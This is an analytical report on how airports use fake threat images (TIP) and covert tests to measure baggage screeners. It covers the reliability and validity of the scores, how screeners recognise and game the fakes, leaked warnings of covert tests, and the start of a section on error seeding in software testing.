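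In the first experiment, the target was a faint letter T on a noisy background. The catch trials probably increased both hits and false alarms, and the evidence for better sensitivity was weak, at odds of about 3 to 1. The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours and were easier to confuse with the background. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to around 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

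Their comparison is less fair to catch trials than it looks, because it used fakes in place of a second reader. The checking rules also differed. With catch trials, a reviewer had two chances to confirm anything the first reader marked, which would by itself increase both hits and false alarms. The experiments show that fakes are a poor replacement for a second reader, at least with seven pairs of students, but they are less informative about adding fakes and changing nothing else.

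Other researchers have found gains in sensitivity. The table lists the results, with those for 2007, 2011 and 2013 as Chen and Howe report them.

| Study | Observers | Readiness to say "yes" | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts, X-ray luggage, 2007 | volunteers | increased | about the same |
| Bursts, cell samples, 2011 | cytologists | increased | improved |
| Bursts, simulated bags, 2013 | newly trained screeners | increased | improved |
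| Catch trials, letters, 2016 | students | probably increased | unclear |
| Catch trials, simulated tumours, 2016 | students | probably increased | no improvement |
| Bursts and scattered fakes, letters, 2026 | students | no visible change | not measurable |

Chen and Howe offer a sensible explanation for the disagreement. In some tasks, rarity makes people more reluctant to report a target but doesn't reduce their sensitivity, so bursts have no lost sensitivity to restore. In other tasks, rarity also reduces sensitivity, and bursts can reverse both effects. By this explanation, injection could help with mammograms like those that Evans and colleagues planted, where the error rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.4 in ordinary work and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the criterion had changed, the fall in misses would have come with a rise in false alarms from 20% to about 42%, but they rose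 only to 27%. However, Chen and Howe expected an improvement with their simulated tumours for the same reason and did not find one.

The results of the 2026 experiments are less favourable than they look. Becker and colleagues found more hits and no more false alarms, and interpret this as a likely gain in sensitivity. But their students almost never raised a false alarm. In the feedback experiment, the overall hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. A looser criterion could produce that gain while raising false alarms only from 1% to about 1.5%, a change that could easily go undetected in such an experiment. The eye tracking is better evidence. Students looked at fewer shapes before finding a target, which supports a real improvement in search, but one that favours targets resembling the fakes.

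Bursts make people more willing to report a target in nearly every experiment that could detect such a change, but they improve sensitivity in only some. The two results from people trained for the job, the cytologists and the new screeners, are the most relevant and were both favourable, but two short experiments are not much evidence for a programme.

Even a real gain in sensitivity can bring many more false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose a burst of frequent targets could give radiologists in ordinary work the error rates they had in the laboratory. Among 1,000 women, four of whom have cancer, they would find on average 0.7 more cancers and call back about 70 more healthy women, or nearly 100 for each extra cancer.

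## What airport records show, 2005 to 2025

Airports have logged screeners' responses to fake threats for decades, whereas the experiments with bursts of frequent targets lasted a few hours at most. Researchers have mostly used these records to study how well TIP scores measure screeners' performance. The records are less useful for testing whether fakes help screeners detect real threats, because they contain only responses to fakes.

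### How consistent the scores are

Screeners' scores differ partly because some screeners are better and partly because some had easier fakes. Reliability is the share of the variance (a measure of spread) in scores that comes from real differences between people. At a reliability of 0.7, the remaining 30% is chance. Textbooks recommend at least 0.7 for comparing groups or forming a first impression of someone, and at least 0.8, ideally 0.9, when the result has consequences for the person.

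Researchers can estimate split-half reliability by splitting each screener's record in two and correlating the scores from the two halves across all screeners. The correlation is high if the same people do well in both halves.

Hofer and Schwaninger compared TIP records from odd days with those from even days, and records from one period of months with those from the next.

| Comparison | Cabin baggage, 333 screeners | Checked baggage, 74 screeners |
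|---|---|---|
| Odd and even days of one month | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Odd and even days of the whole study | 0.33 (7 months) | 0.94 (16 months) |
| One period and the next | 0.32 to 0.58 | 0.60 to 0.75 |

The cabin scores were too unreliable to judge individual screeners, even after seven months. Nearly all the cabin screeners had very high hit rates, so their scores differed little. They had already worked with the same image library for several weeks under shared logins, and Hofer and Schwaninger suspected that most had reached their best scores before the study began.

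The checked-baggage library was harder, and results on its CTIs (fixed images of whole bags) depended less on chance than results on threats projected at random into passengers' bags. Because the libraries differed in both ways, the study can't show which difference mattered more.

For checked baggage, scores from successive periods agreed less closely than scores from odd and even days, which suggests that screeners' performance changed over the months. A score can therefore be accurate for the past half-year but less useful for predicting the next.

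### How many fakes a reliable score needs

A longer test is more reliable because good and bad luck even out. If a test becomes k times as long, each person's total score contains k times as much real ability, so the variance due to real differences grows by k². Chance errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only by k. The Spearman-Brown formula follows from this:

r2 = k r1 / (1 + (k − 1) r1)

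Here r1 is the reliability of the original test and r2 is that of the longer one.

In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin results, whole months correlated better with each other than the odd and even days of one month did. The formula explains this, because the odd days make up only half a month. Doubling the data raises a reliability of 0.19 to 0.38/1.19, or 0.32, which is the lowest correlation they found between successive periods. But the formula also predicts a correlation of about 0.62 between the odd and even days of seven months, and the actual figure was 0.33. It was therefore worth checking whether the formula works for TIP at all.

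Buser and colleagues did this with 1,199,838 responses from 728 cabin screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. They sorted each screener's responses by time and paired consecutive ones. They drew pairs at random and put one response from each pair in each half, so that both halves covered the same weeks. They correlated the halves across screeners, repeated the procedure 10,000 times and averaged the results. As the halves grew from 5 to 50 responses, reliability rose almost exactly as the formula predicts.

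An airport can therefore calculate how many fakes it needs. In the first half-year, 93 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Rearranging the formula gives the factor by which the test must grow to reach 0.9:

k = 0.9 × (1 − 0.7) / (0.7 × (1 − 0.9)) = 3.86

Multiplying 93 by 3.86 gives about 359 fakes. Buser and colleagues report 357, and the difference comes from rounding. The table shows their results for four of the eight half-years.

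| Half-year | Fakes for 0.7 | Fakes for 0.8 | Fakes for 0.9 | Screeners with too few fakes for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2015 | 93 | 159 | 357 | 25% |
| July to December 2017 | 112 | 191 | 429 | 21% |
| July to December 2018 | 142 | 243 | 547 | 46% |
| January to June 2019 | 189 | 324 | 728 | 82% |

Buser and colleagues conclude that about 100 fakes are enough for a reliability of 0.7 if the average hit rate is below 90%. That reliability is high enough to split screeners into two groups for a trial of new equipment, but not to send someone for retraining. Decisions about individuals need a reliability of 0.8, and in the last half-year only 18% of screeners saw enough fakes to reach it.

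Monthly scores, which the US retraining rule uses, are much less reliable. At this airport, the average screener saw about 58 fakes a month over the four years. By the formula, a score from 58 fakes would have a reliability of 0.59 under the conditions of the first half-year and 0.42 under those of the last. At 0.42, chance would account for more than half of the variance between screeners' monthly scores.

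TIP also offers the least to people who screen least, who also get the least practice. By the last half-year, a quarter of the airport's screeners saw fewer than 100 fake threat images, partly because more of them were spending time in other areas or on machines outside the study.

### Why good scores are harder to tell apart

The number of fakes needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled in four years, from 93 to 189. Random error in the scores fell over that time, but the real differences between screeners shrank even faster. The average hit rate rose over the same period and passed 90%. When nearly all screeners catch nearly all the fakes, their scores are too close together to separate the best from the merely good.

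Suppose the average hit rate was 80% at the start and 92% at the end. The variance due to chance in a single response, which is the hit rate times the miss rate, would then have fallen from 0.16 to 0.074. For the number of fakes needed to have still risen from 93 to 189, the standard deviation of screeners' true hit rates must have fallen from about 6.3 percentage points to about 3.0. Differences between screeners would have been about half as large, so detecting them would have taken more fakes even with less noise.

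Reliability can therefore fall because screeners have improved. If they have all become excellent, it matters little that the scores no longer rank them. But hit rates can also rise because screeners have learned to recognise the fake images, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two causes. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. This makes screeners' scores differ again but lowers the average, so an airport that does it can no longer compare this year's hit rate with last year's.

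### Scores and real weapons

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. In *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance*, Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues (2008) analysed 16,329 responses by about 700 screeners at a large European airport to fakes. Hit rates depended on the angle at which the object was shown and how much other objects covered it. Bag size and clutter made no significant difference.

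They cautioned that TIP scores may under-represent small bags, because the software sometimes abandons a projection and probably does so more often when the bag is small. They were also unsure how closely the scores match performance when someone has deliberately hidden a weapon in a difficult bag. A smuggler can put a knife behind a laptop, edge-on to the X-rays, whereas TIP produces that arrangement only by chance.

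Covert tests are the obvious check, since they use real objects that a person has hidden. Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018), in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, had TSA officers search 72 simulated bags on a tablet. Officers who did well on the tablet were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint. The study also compared TIP scores with covert tests. According to Buser and colleagues, the correlation was 0.31 in one data set, while a second showed none, and Mitroff's team concluded that the validity of TIP scores remained unclear. (Mitroff and Sharpe co-own a company that assesses aviation security performance, as Mitroff and colleagues' 2017 poster discloses, so they had a commercial interest in the tablet test.)

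Covert tests are rare, so each screener's score on them is very rough. Someone who has taken three can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If screeners take 2.5 tests each on average and their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, even a perfect measure of their ability would correlate with their test results at only about 0.2. A correlation of 0.31, which means that one measure accounts for only about 10% of the variance in the other, is therefore not as poor as it looks, and a missing correlation is weak evidence against TIP.

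Buser and colleagues avoided part of this problem by analysing each covert test separately instead of giving every screener a covert-test score. For each test, they averaged the screener's responses to fakes in the six months before and after it. Their statistical model also accounted for the kind of item (gun, bomb, knife or other), the checkpoint, the type of X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test.

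Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests. The odds of passing were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP hit rate. If a screener with an average hit rate had a 79% chance of passing a test, a screener one standard deviation above average would have roughly an 85% chance, and one the same distance below would have roughly a 72% chance. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in odds is fairly wide, from about 25% to 72%, but well above zero.

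The paper has some minor inconsistencies. It gives the odds ratio as 1.481 in the text and 1.463 in the table. Only the second matches the table's coefficient, though both would lead to the same conclusion. It reports 1,184 covert tests in some places and 1,194 in another, and either 468 or 474 screeners. The counts for the four kinds of item add up to 1,483, which leaves some doubt about how many tests went into the model.

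The difficulty of the test mattered much more than the screener's TIP score. In the model, a screener with an average TIP score has about an 82% chance of finding a gun in the easiest tests, 61% at the next level and 35% in the hardest. Hindsight may explain some of this gap, because the quality control team rated the difficulty again after each test, when it already knew whether the screener had passed. Still, a competent attacker would try to make a gun as hard to find as in the hardest tests, and neither a 79% pass rate nor a 90% TIP score is a good predictor of whether a screener would find it.

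TIP scores are therefore better for ranking screeners than for estimating how many real weapons they catch. Screeners had a higher hit rate on fakes than in covert tests, and Buser and colleagues suggest that unrealistically easy fakes may partly explain the difference. They warn that a screener who catches 90% of fakes should not be expected to catch 90% of real threats.

The result also applies to a much more reliable score than airports normally use. The researchers had an average of 1,072 responses to fakes per screener, enough for a reliability above 0.9. A monthly score depends far more on chance and would predict covert tests less well. Some of the responses also came after the covert test, when the quality control team had already discussed the outcome with the screener. The study therefore shows that the two kinds of performance are correlated, but not quite that one can be forecast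 from the other.

Part of the link between TIP scores and covert test results may reflect how readily screeners press the button, since pressing it more often raises the hit rate on both fakes and covert tests. Buser and colleagues could not check this because the airport's records did not allow them to calculate false alarm rates. A high TIP score suggests that a screener catches more weapons, but that screener may not be better at telling weapons from harmless items.

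### Workload and time at the screen

TIP records are also useful for studying working conditions. If the same screeners catch fewer fakes late in a session than early in it, and the mix of fakes stays the same throughout, neither differences in skill nor unrealistic images can explain the drop.

In 2016 Meuter and Lacherez used TIP records to study how workload and session length affect detection. According to CASRA, performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A later four-month field study also found that hit rates declined with time at the screen, and declined faster under a heavy workload. European rules let screeners inspect images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, so on a busy morning the decline could begin halfway through an ordinary session.

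The fakes appeared throughout these sessions, so at the rates airports use, TIP does not eliminate the decline in detection over a watch. It may still reduce the decline, but researchers can't tell without knowing how quickly detection falls when there are no fakes, which can't be learned from TIP records.

In a simulation of cabin baggage screening, by contrast, professional screeners who worked for 60 minutes performed no worse at the end, whether or not they took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, although those without breaks reported more distress. One bag in eight contained a threat, about four times the 2.9% rate of fakes at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. The frequent threats may have kept the screeners alert. But the screeners also knew they were in an experiment and had no queue of passengers beside them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

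Workload also affects how fair the scores are. A screener who always works the morning rush may catch fewer fakes than an equally good colleague on the quiet late shift. Comparing a screener's scores on odd and even days would not reveal the effect of the shift, because it influences both. Airports could reduce this bias by comparing people who work similar hours, or by recording how many bags passed in the minutes before each fake.

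### Gaps in the American records

The U.S. data are incomplete, even though airports across the country used TIP and were required to submit their results every month. GAO reported in 2016 that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no TIP results in fiscal year 2013. Others may have submitted only some of theirs.

TSA blamed its new X-ray machines, which it introduced at some airports between 2009 and 2012. The machines were incompatible with the TIP software, so staff turned TIP off for an extended period. Many older machines could not send results automatically, and some airports did not send them by hand. TSA had no procedure for checking which airports had reported. GAO withheld the scores from its public report because they were sensitive and it doubted their reliability.

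TSA headquarters used the results mainly to maintain the image library. It could replace images that almost everyone caught and review those that almost everyone missed. It had not looked for national trends in the scores because it regarded TIP as a tool for local managers. Officials at all ten airports that GAO contacted said managers used the scores to decide who needed training.

TSA's covert tests were unreliable too. Its local staff ran about 6,500 a year, with volunteers and borrowed officials posing as passengers. In 2015 a contractor ran the same type of test at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than in the local tests. TSA suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports told GAO it was hard to find people the screeners would not recognise, and one small airport used new recruits and staff from other government agencies.

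This matters for TIP because its scores are judged against covert tests. If screeners recognise the tester, they pass however well or badly they read X-ray images, which weakens the link between TIP scores and covert test results. That could be one reason the American data were so mixed, although it is unclear whether Mitroff's study used results from this programme.

GAO asked TSA to collect complete results and analyse them nationally. TSA issued new instructions in October 2016 and began following up with airports whose data were missing. In July 2017, TSA told GAO that it had analysed several months of TIP data. It called TIP an effective way to keep screeners vigilant, but said that randomly chosen images could not provide the information needed to design training. It would rely instead on covert tests, dedicated image-interpretation sessions and intelligence about current threats. GAO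 accepted this and closed the recommendation.

The published account gives no evidence for the claim that fake threat images kept screeners vigilant. Several months of TIP scores could show that screeners were catching the fake images, but not whether screeners would have been less vigilant without them.

### Whether the fakes improve detection

If an airport's TIP hit rate rises from 80% to 92%, its screeners are catching a larger share of the fake threats. The rise is also reasonable evidence that they are watching their screens, since a screener who paid no attention would score badly on any image library.

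But several other changes can raise the score even if the fakes don't improve detection of real threats. Screeners may become familiar with the images, press the button more readily (which brings more false alarms), or improve because of classroom training. When Schwaninger and colleagues gave 200 screeners at five European sites a separate test, hours of computer-based training correlated at 0.63 with sensitivity. This does not prove that training improved sensitivity, but it makes training a serious rival explanation wherever an airport uses both training and fakes.

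The workforce may change as well. The airport in the 2025 study employed between 403 and 500 screeners in any half-year but 728 over the whole period, so many must have joined or left. If weak screeners leave or fail their retraining, the average rises without anyone improving. An airport could use its records to follow the same people over time and rule this out.

Covert tests of constant difficulty would be a better guide. If screeners passed more of them each year while the TIP hit rate rose, familiarity with the library could not explain the improvement. Buser and colleagues report only one average for the four years, so their study does not show whether detection of real items improved. Even a rising pass rate would not show whether the fakes, the training or greater experience caused the improvement.

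The direct way to find out whether TIP improves detection is to compare screening with and without it, using tests with real items. None of the airport studies described here did this. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue only that TIP could improve detection, because regular feedback motivates people.

TSA accidentally came close to such a comparison when it turned TIP off at some airports and left it running at others. But the airports without TIP also had new X-ray machines, which could have changed detection, and the covert tests of those years were unreliable. A useful trial would have to switch TIP on and off at random on the same kind of machine, with testers the screeners did not know.

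Comparing covert test results with and without TIP would take a feasible number of tests. Suppose screeners pass 79% of covert tests without TIP and 84% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 940 tests with TIP and 940 without. If TIP raised the rate to 89%, they would need about 210 of each. The real numbers would be somewhat higher, because tests at the same airport tend to have similar results. At its usual pace, the airport in the 2025 study would need more than six years to collect 1,880 tests. TSA ran that many in about three and a half months, although some would not have involved an X-ray image.

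A gain of five points may be optimistic, because students in the laboratory gained five to eight points when experimenters injected far more targets than any airport does. With fakes in only 2% or 3% of bags, the true gain could be one or two points, and a trial would need many thousands of tests to detect it. A small trial with no clear result would therefore not show that TIP is useless. The trial would also have to record what each bag search found, since needless searches could increase much more than real detections.

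## How people recognise and game injected tests, 2000s to 2025

A screener can earn a good TIP score without getting any better at finding weapons, because the airport's log records a hit whenever the screener presses the button on a fake, for whatever reason. Some fakes look artificial, and screeners recognise others they have seen before. A colleague may also point one out, and a screener who presses the button whenever in doubt will catch nearly all of them.

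### What screeners know about the fakes

For *Airport security contradictions* (2017), the ethnographer Bassetti observed an international airport in northern Italy for 13 months from April 2013. More than 100 guards worked at its security checkpoint, and she later interviewed 24 of them.

The guards spotted fakes by remembering images from earlier shifts. On some monitors, they could also see that the pixels along the edges of an inserted object had a slightly different brightness. Some inserted objects did not suit the rest of the bag or the passenger who seemed to own it.

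A guard could do all this without knowing what the object was. One guard caught a fake that showed three round things and wondered aloud what they were. A colleague recognised "the three balls" and said they had once fooled him too. When Bassetti asked what the objects were, the first guard guessed bombs, and neither of them pursued the question. The software had recorded a detected threat, but the guard had mainly learned to recognise a picture. That might help with a real object of the same shape, though probably not with a different kind of bomb.

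Guards usually showed each fake to any colleagues who were free, even if they had caught it themselves. This makes a library's images familiar sooner than its size suggests. The Italian library held 6,000 images, and the company responsible for the X-ray equipment replaced it every six months. At 58 fakes a month, the average at the airport that Buser's team studied, a guard would see about 350 fakes in six months, and only about ten would be repeats. But 100 guards together would see each image about six times, so a guard could learn many images from colleagues before being tested on them.

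Guards also tipped each other off. A guard who noticed a fake on a colleague's monitor could alert the colleague before the 15 seconds for a response ran out. Bassetti's later paper, *The tacit dimension of expertise* (2021), describes how screeners get colleagues to act with very little explanation, because both can see the same screen and each expects the other to understand it. This is useful in ordinary work, since a colleague may spot a real knife that the guard missed. But it also means that a guard's TIP score depends partly on colleagues. A guard who catches 75% of fakes alone would score 82.5% if colleagues pointed out 30% of the rest.

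### Images that look wrong

Bassetti's account prompted Riz à Porta and colleagues to find out how often fake threats look artificial. In their 2022 study, they first interviewed nine screeners about eight possible artefacts. A fake can seem to pass through another object (a placement artefact) or lie at an odd angle to everything around it (an alignment artefact). It can also have the wrong distortion, colour, size, resolution or edges, or a pale halo around it.

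Five of the nine had noticed placement or alignment artefacts on the job, but few mentioned any of the other artefacts. None had noticed clues outside the image, such as a noise from the computer or a short delay. Four complained that some fakes showed a threat where no terrorist would put it. An image of a gun lying on top of a small purse may be technically perfect, but hardly anyone would try to smuggle a gun that way.

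In the main study, 51 other screeners rated 600 fakes from 14 X-ray machines at a European airport, with at least 12 screeners rating each image on a seven-point scale. The researchers counted an artefact as present if the average rating, rounded to a whole number, was five or more. They took half the images from winter and half from summer because passengers pack differently in each season. They also included extra fakes that screeners had missed at work, and corrected for this when calculating the percentages.

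| Screeners' judgement | All fakes | Threat in a bag | Threat among loose items in a tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement artefact | 17% | 3% | 37% |
| Alignment artefact | 15% | 6% | 25% |
| Either artefact | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| Any of these | 34% | 8% | 65% |

About a third of the fakes were therefore unrealistic in some way, and most of those showed loose items such as shoes, jackets and laptops in a tray. (The paper's figure for fakes in bags is 42%, but its overall percentages are consistent only if more than half were in bags.) A full bag has many layers, so a gun can overlap a shoe in the image without seeming to pass through it.

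The raters did not agree that any image had the wrong colour, size, resolution or edges. This seems to contradict the Italian guards, who had noticed odd pixels at the edges, but the software or monitors may have differed. An odd appearance is also an unreliable sign of a fake. A large weapon such as a machine gun can look out of proportion in a bag even when its size is correct, so a screener who assumed that odd-looking weapons were fake could mistake a real one for a test.

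The ratings probably overstate what screeners notice at work. When first asked whether an image looked artificial in general, the raters said yes for only 14%. The 24% figure came from asking about particular flaws, after an hour of instruction on what to look for.

### How much the flaws help

A flaw affects the score only if it helps screeners find the threat. In December 2025 Riz à Porta and colleagues published an experiment that tested 83 screeners on the same 600 fakes. The screeners came from the airport where the fakes had appeared, and none had taken part in the rating study. Each judged 150 images with a threat and 450 without one, and had to mark the position of anything suspicious. At least 20 screeners saw each fake, so the researchers could calculate how often screeners missed it.

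They then used path analysis, a set of linked regressions, to estimate how much each feature of an image changed the miss rate with the others held constant. Screeners found misaligned threats more easily, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find than the rest.

The researchers attribute the difference to when a screener can notice each flaw. A tilted object among neatly aligned ones attracts the eye before the screener knows what it is. A screener can see that a bomb passes through the heel of a shoe only after recognising the bomb and the shoe as separate objects, and by then has usually found the threat. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not track eye movements and so could not test it.

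The estimated effect of misalignment on the airport's score is small. Images with an alignment artefact had an average alignment rating 2.17 points higher than those without, and each point went with a miss rate about 3 percentage points lower. Without the artefact, screeners would therefore miss such a threat about 6.5 percentage points more often:

2.17 × 3 ≈ 6.5

Only about one fake in six was misaligned, so the overall miss rate would rise by 6.5/6, or 1.1 percentage points, which at the airport would take it from 11.7% to 12.8%. Given the uncertainty in the estimated effect, the increase could be roughly 0.6 to 1.6 points, if the model is right.

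Simple bags inflated the score far more. The detection rate was about 10 points lower when the researchers left out fakes in low-complexity images. A smuggler would probably choose a crowded bag, which is one more reason not to read the score as the share of real weapons that screeners would catch.

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that screeners mainly search for threats and not for artefacts. Screeners caught 88% of the fakes at the airport, but could have caught only about one in six by noticing misalignment alone. This shows only that they did not rely entirely on misalignment, since they could have used flaws where they existed and searched properly elsewhere. A better argument is that other features mattered more. The difficulty of the threat item had about three times the effect of misalignment, and the extent to which other objects covered the item had about twice the effect. The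 researchers add these two together when they say that other features had about five times the effect.

The conclusion also depends on the model's assumptions, because the researchers compared existing images and did not add or remove flaws. Raters may notice a threat's tilt because the threat is already easy to see, in which case the tilt did not make it easier to find. An experiment that rotated the same gun in the same bag would settle this. All the images came from one airport and showed the baggage from a single angle, and different flaws may matter in CT images.

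The experiment did not measure how much memory contributes to the score. The screeners worked at the airport that used these fakes, so they may have recognised some of the threat items in flawless images. The model would not reveal this, because it based an item's difficulty on how often screeners at the airport had missed it, which reflects both the item's angle and how well people know it. The small estimate for misalignment suggests that this flaw has little effect on the score, but much of the score may still be due to familiarity.

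### When the score becomes the target

In autumn 2013 the private security company that employed the guards in Italy began sending a disciplinary letter to any guard whose monthly hit rate fell below 80%. The penalty was unpaid extra hours, a cut in wages or both. The three guards with the highest rates received fuel vouchers worth 50 euros.

At about the same time, the X-ray company installed a new library of fakes. Until then, most fakes had shown weapons or parts of bombs. Many now showed nail files or large bottles of liquid, and some showed small bottles that passengers may carry but must take out of their bags. The two companies had not coordinated their decisions, which together made the guards' position much worse. Ordinary baggage is full of bottles, and a guard could lose pay for missing a fake one.

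According to Bassetti, the guards responded by pressing the TIP button for nearly every container except trays with shoes or a laptop. The message that followed showed whether there was a fake. One guard said he pressed for all liquids before sending a bag back for a check, because he could not tell whether the bottle was real.

The effect on the score is easy to calculate. If a guard notices a share h of the fakes and presses at random on a share g of the images that seem harmless, the hit rate becomes

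h + (1 − h)g.

A guard who notices 70% of the fakes can reach 80% by also pressing on a third of the images that look harmless. In a thousand bags, that adds about 300 needless presses. The strategy is practical only if a press doesn't have to lead to a bag search. At the Italian airport, pressing stopped the belt, and the queues grew longer.

Guards also had a reason for the practice besides self-interest. They said that watching for fake sweets and bottles distracted them from dangerous objects. As one put it, "But then you forget the knife!" In their view, clearing possible fakes with the button left them more attention for dangerous objects. Bassetti did not measure detection, so it is unclear whether they were right. Either way, their hit rate no longer showed how carefully they looked.

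Colleagues and supervisors had previously treated frequent needless presses as a sign of insecurity and inexperience. After the change, even the guards' middle manager accepted the practice and told one guard that he was quite right to press. The manager had to answer to his superiors, the airport and the aviation authorities for the guards' performance, so he had little reason to discourage a habit that raised their scores.

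Guards held meetings about the penalties, some with their union, and took the matter to the labour inspectorate. The company eventually replaced the penalties with letters that reported a low score and required two hours of extra computer training. But guards kept objecting, partly because TIP results still counted in the test they had to pass every three years to keep working as screeners. The ranking and vouchers did not stop them from helping one another with fakes.

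### What screeners think of being tested

Most of the guards approved of the idea behind TIP and enjoyed testing themselves against it. Despite the risk of a bad score, almost all preferred working at the monitor to the other checkpoint positions, because they could sit down and rarely had to deal with passengers. One guard described the whole job as stressful, but blamed the stress on angry passengers and the various managers.

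Guards objected to tests that seemed unfair or unlike the job. One guard photographed a fake he had missed, a small multi-tool card that was not a prohibited item, so he could contest the letter he expected. Others suspected the company wanted a record that would let it dismiss people cheaply. When aviation inspectors made guards judge four complicated bags in under 30 seconds, almost without stopping the belt, one guard complained that her job was security and not a race.

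Guards also complained that the monthly rate ignored how long each person spent at the screen. The complaint was reasonable, because a competent guard who sees few fakes in a month is more likely to fall below the threshold by chance. Perfect scores are also more likely when a guard sees few fakes, so vouchers are awarded partly by luck.

Once guards considered the scores illegitimate, the letters had much less effect on them. Guards showed the letters openly to colleagues, and a low score no longer embarrassed them. This is a serious problem for a programme that relies on feedback to motivate people, because a screener who does not believe the score has little reason to learn from it.

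Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) suggest that more realistic fakes would make TIP more motivating because screeners would see the score as a fairer measure of their work. They based this on general research about feedback and did not measure motivation. Bassetti's interviews make the suggestion plausible, but they come from one airport during a labour dispute. Neither source shows whether being tested makes screeners more stressed or more motivated overall.

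### Warnings of covert tests

Screeners can game a covert test if someone warns them that a tester is coming, but not by spotting a badly merged image.

At San Francisco International Airport, a contractor, Covenant Aviation Security, did the screening for TSA. Between August 2003 and May 2004, control centre staff followed covert testers through the airport on surveillance cameras and on foot. They told the checkpoints when a tester was coming and what the person looked like, according to *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes TSA. Some of the testers worked for the inspector general.

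The practice grew out of TSA managers' reasonable wish for the control centre to keep intruders in view. On 6 February 2003 a security breach had emptied the airport's largest terminal, at an estimated cost of $800,000, and later that month a television news team carried out its own unauthorised tests. However, operators could use the same cameras and radios to follow testers and help screeners pass.

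TSA's managers at the airport denied ordering anyone to describe the testers and said that if the contractor's staff had done so, they had acted alone. The contractor's staff gave the investigators evidence that a TSA manager had given the order verbally. The investigators referred the question of TSA's involvement to their Office of Investigation, which handles criminal cases and misconduct.

The descriptions stopped when a control-centre employee refused to give them and urged the contractor's managers to intervene. The inspector general dates this to May 2004, but the contractor's president did not write to TSA about ending the practice until 24 November, two days after managers received a screener's letter of allegations. Until January 2005, the control centre still told checkpoint supervisors when a round of tests was beginning. Even without a description, such a notice can make everyone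 more careful for a day, so the results may be better than the checkpoint's usual performance.

A wider warning followed on 28 April 2006, while the inspector general was testing 14 airports across the country. A TSA communications office emailed a "Notice of Possible Security Test" to about 388 of the agency's staff. It described two testers and their methods, including boarding passes with altered dates and an identity card whose photograph clearly did not match the woman carrying it. A senior official recalled the message after 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had received it.

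The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) traced the text to airline or airport security staff. TSA argued that its duty officer was passing on a warning about possible impostors, not trying to help anyone pass a test. The investigators found this hard to believe, because the email mentioned government testing and nobody at TSA had alerted the FBI or its own intelligence staff. The recall of the email suggests that at least one official recognised the problem. Yet TSA did not tell the testers, who still had 11 airports to visit and could have changed their methods or sent different people.

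Four recipients worked at three of those airports. Neither investigation measured how much the warnings improved the results, so the affected scores cannot be corrected.

Complete secrecy is not practical, because armed police may confront a tester who seems to be carrying a bomb, and the airport may close, as one in Alabama did. The inspector general therefore continued to warn the airport police and TSA's director at each airport, although the director may have an interest in a good result. San Francisco's 2005 rule was a sensible compromise because it let the control centre know that a test was under way but barred it from telling the checkpoints. TSA's own testers limited the risk by giving notice immediately before they began. By 2019, GAO found that TSA had become better at running covert tests, but that its new process for fixing the weaknesses they revealed had not fully worked.

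### Making the score harder to game

Airports already renew their libraries, which removes images that screeners have memorised, but the Italian case shows that the contents matter as much as the schedule. Replacing all 6,000 images gave the guards new pictures to learn, and the many bottles and nail files gave them a reason to press constantly. An airport could avoid this by first testing new images on a few screeners and removing any that they cannot tell from permitted items.

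Riz à Porta and colleagues propose placing more fakes in bags of at least medium complexity. Only 6% of the fakes in such images had artefacts, compared with 24% of all fakes. The software would need to estimate complexity before choosing a bag. An existing method estimates it from the amount of fine detail, which indicates clutter, and the share of very dark pixels, which indicates dense objects. Airports would have to calibrate this method for each type of X-ray machine. The researchers calculated the benefit from existing images and have not tried the change at a checkpoint.

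The change would also lower everyone's score. If the average hit rate fell from 88% to about 78%, an airport that retrains screeners who score below 80% would be retraining its average screener. It would need a new threshold, and should warn staff that the drop does not mean they have become worse. Some fakes should still appear among loose items in trays, because screeners who never saw one there might stop looking there.

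Neither measure prevents guards from pressing at every doubt. Counting false alarms does, at least in principle. If f is the share of harmless bags on which a guard would press anyway, random extra presses raise that share to f + (1 − f)g. The difference between the hit rate and the false alarm rate then becomes

(h − f)(1 − g),

so it shrinks as the guard presses more. For a guard with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the difference is 65 points. Pressing on a third of the remaining images raises the hit rate to 80% but cuts the difference to about 43 points.

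Hofer and Schwaninger's proposal to record what each bag search finds would supply part of the missing information. But when a press does not lead to a search, the airport would also have to record why the guard pressed. A guard who presses to ask whether a suspicious bottle is fake before sending it for a check is doing the job properly, but in a simple count that press would look the same as a random one. If pay depended on the count, guards might hesitate to press when they had real doubts.

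## Planted cases in software, laboratories, crowdwork and email, 1970s to 2025

An airport can count the fake weapons its screeners miss but not the real ones, because hardly any real ones turn up. Most programs, by contrast, contain plenty of real bugs, so software testers find both real and planted ones. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM used both kinds to estimate how many real bugs the testers had not yet found.

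### Estimating the bugs that remain

In error seeding, Mills's method, someone adds known bugs to a program without telling the testers. Gerald Weinberg, who wrote about the psychology of programming, proposed much the same thing at about the same time but was more interested in motivation. He argued that programmers would search much harder if they knew the program contained errors that somebody else had put there.

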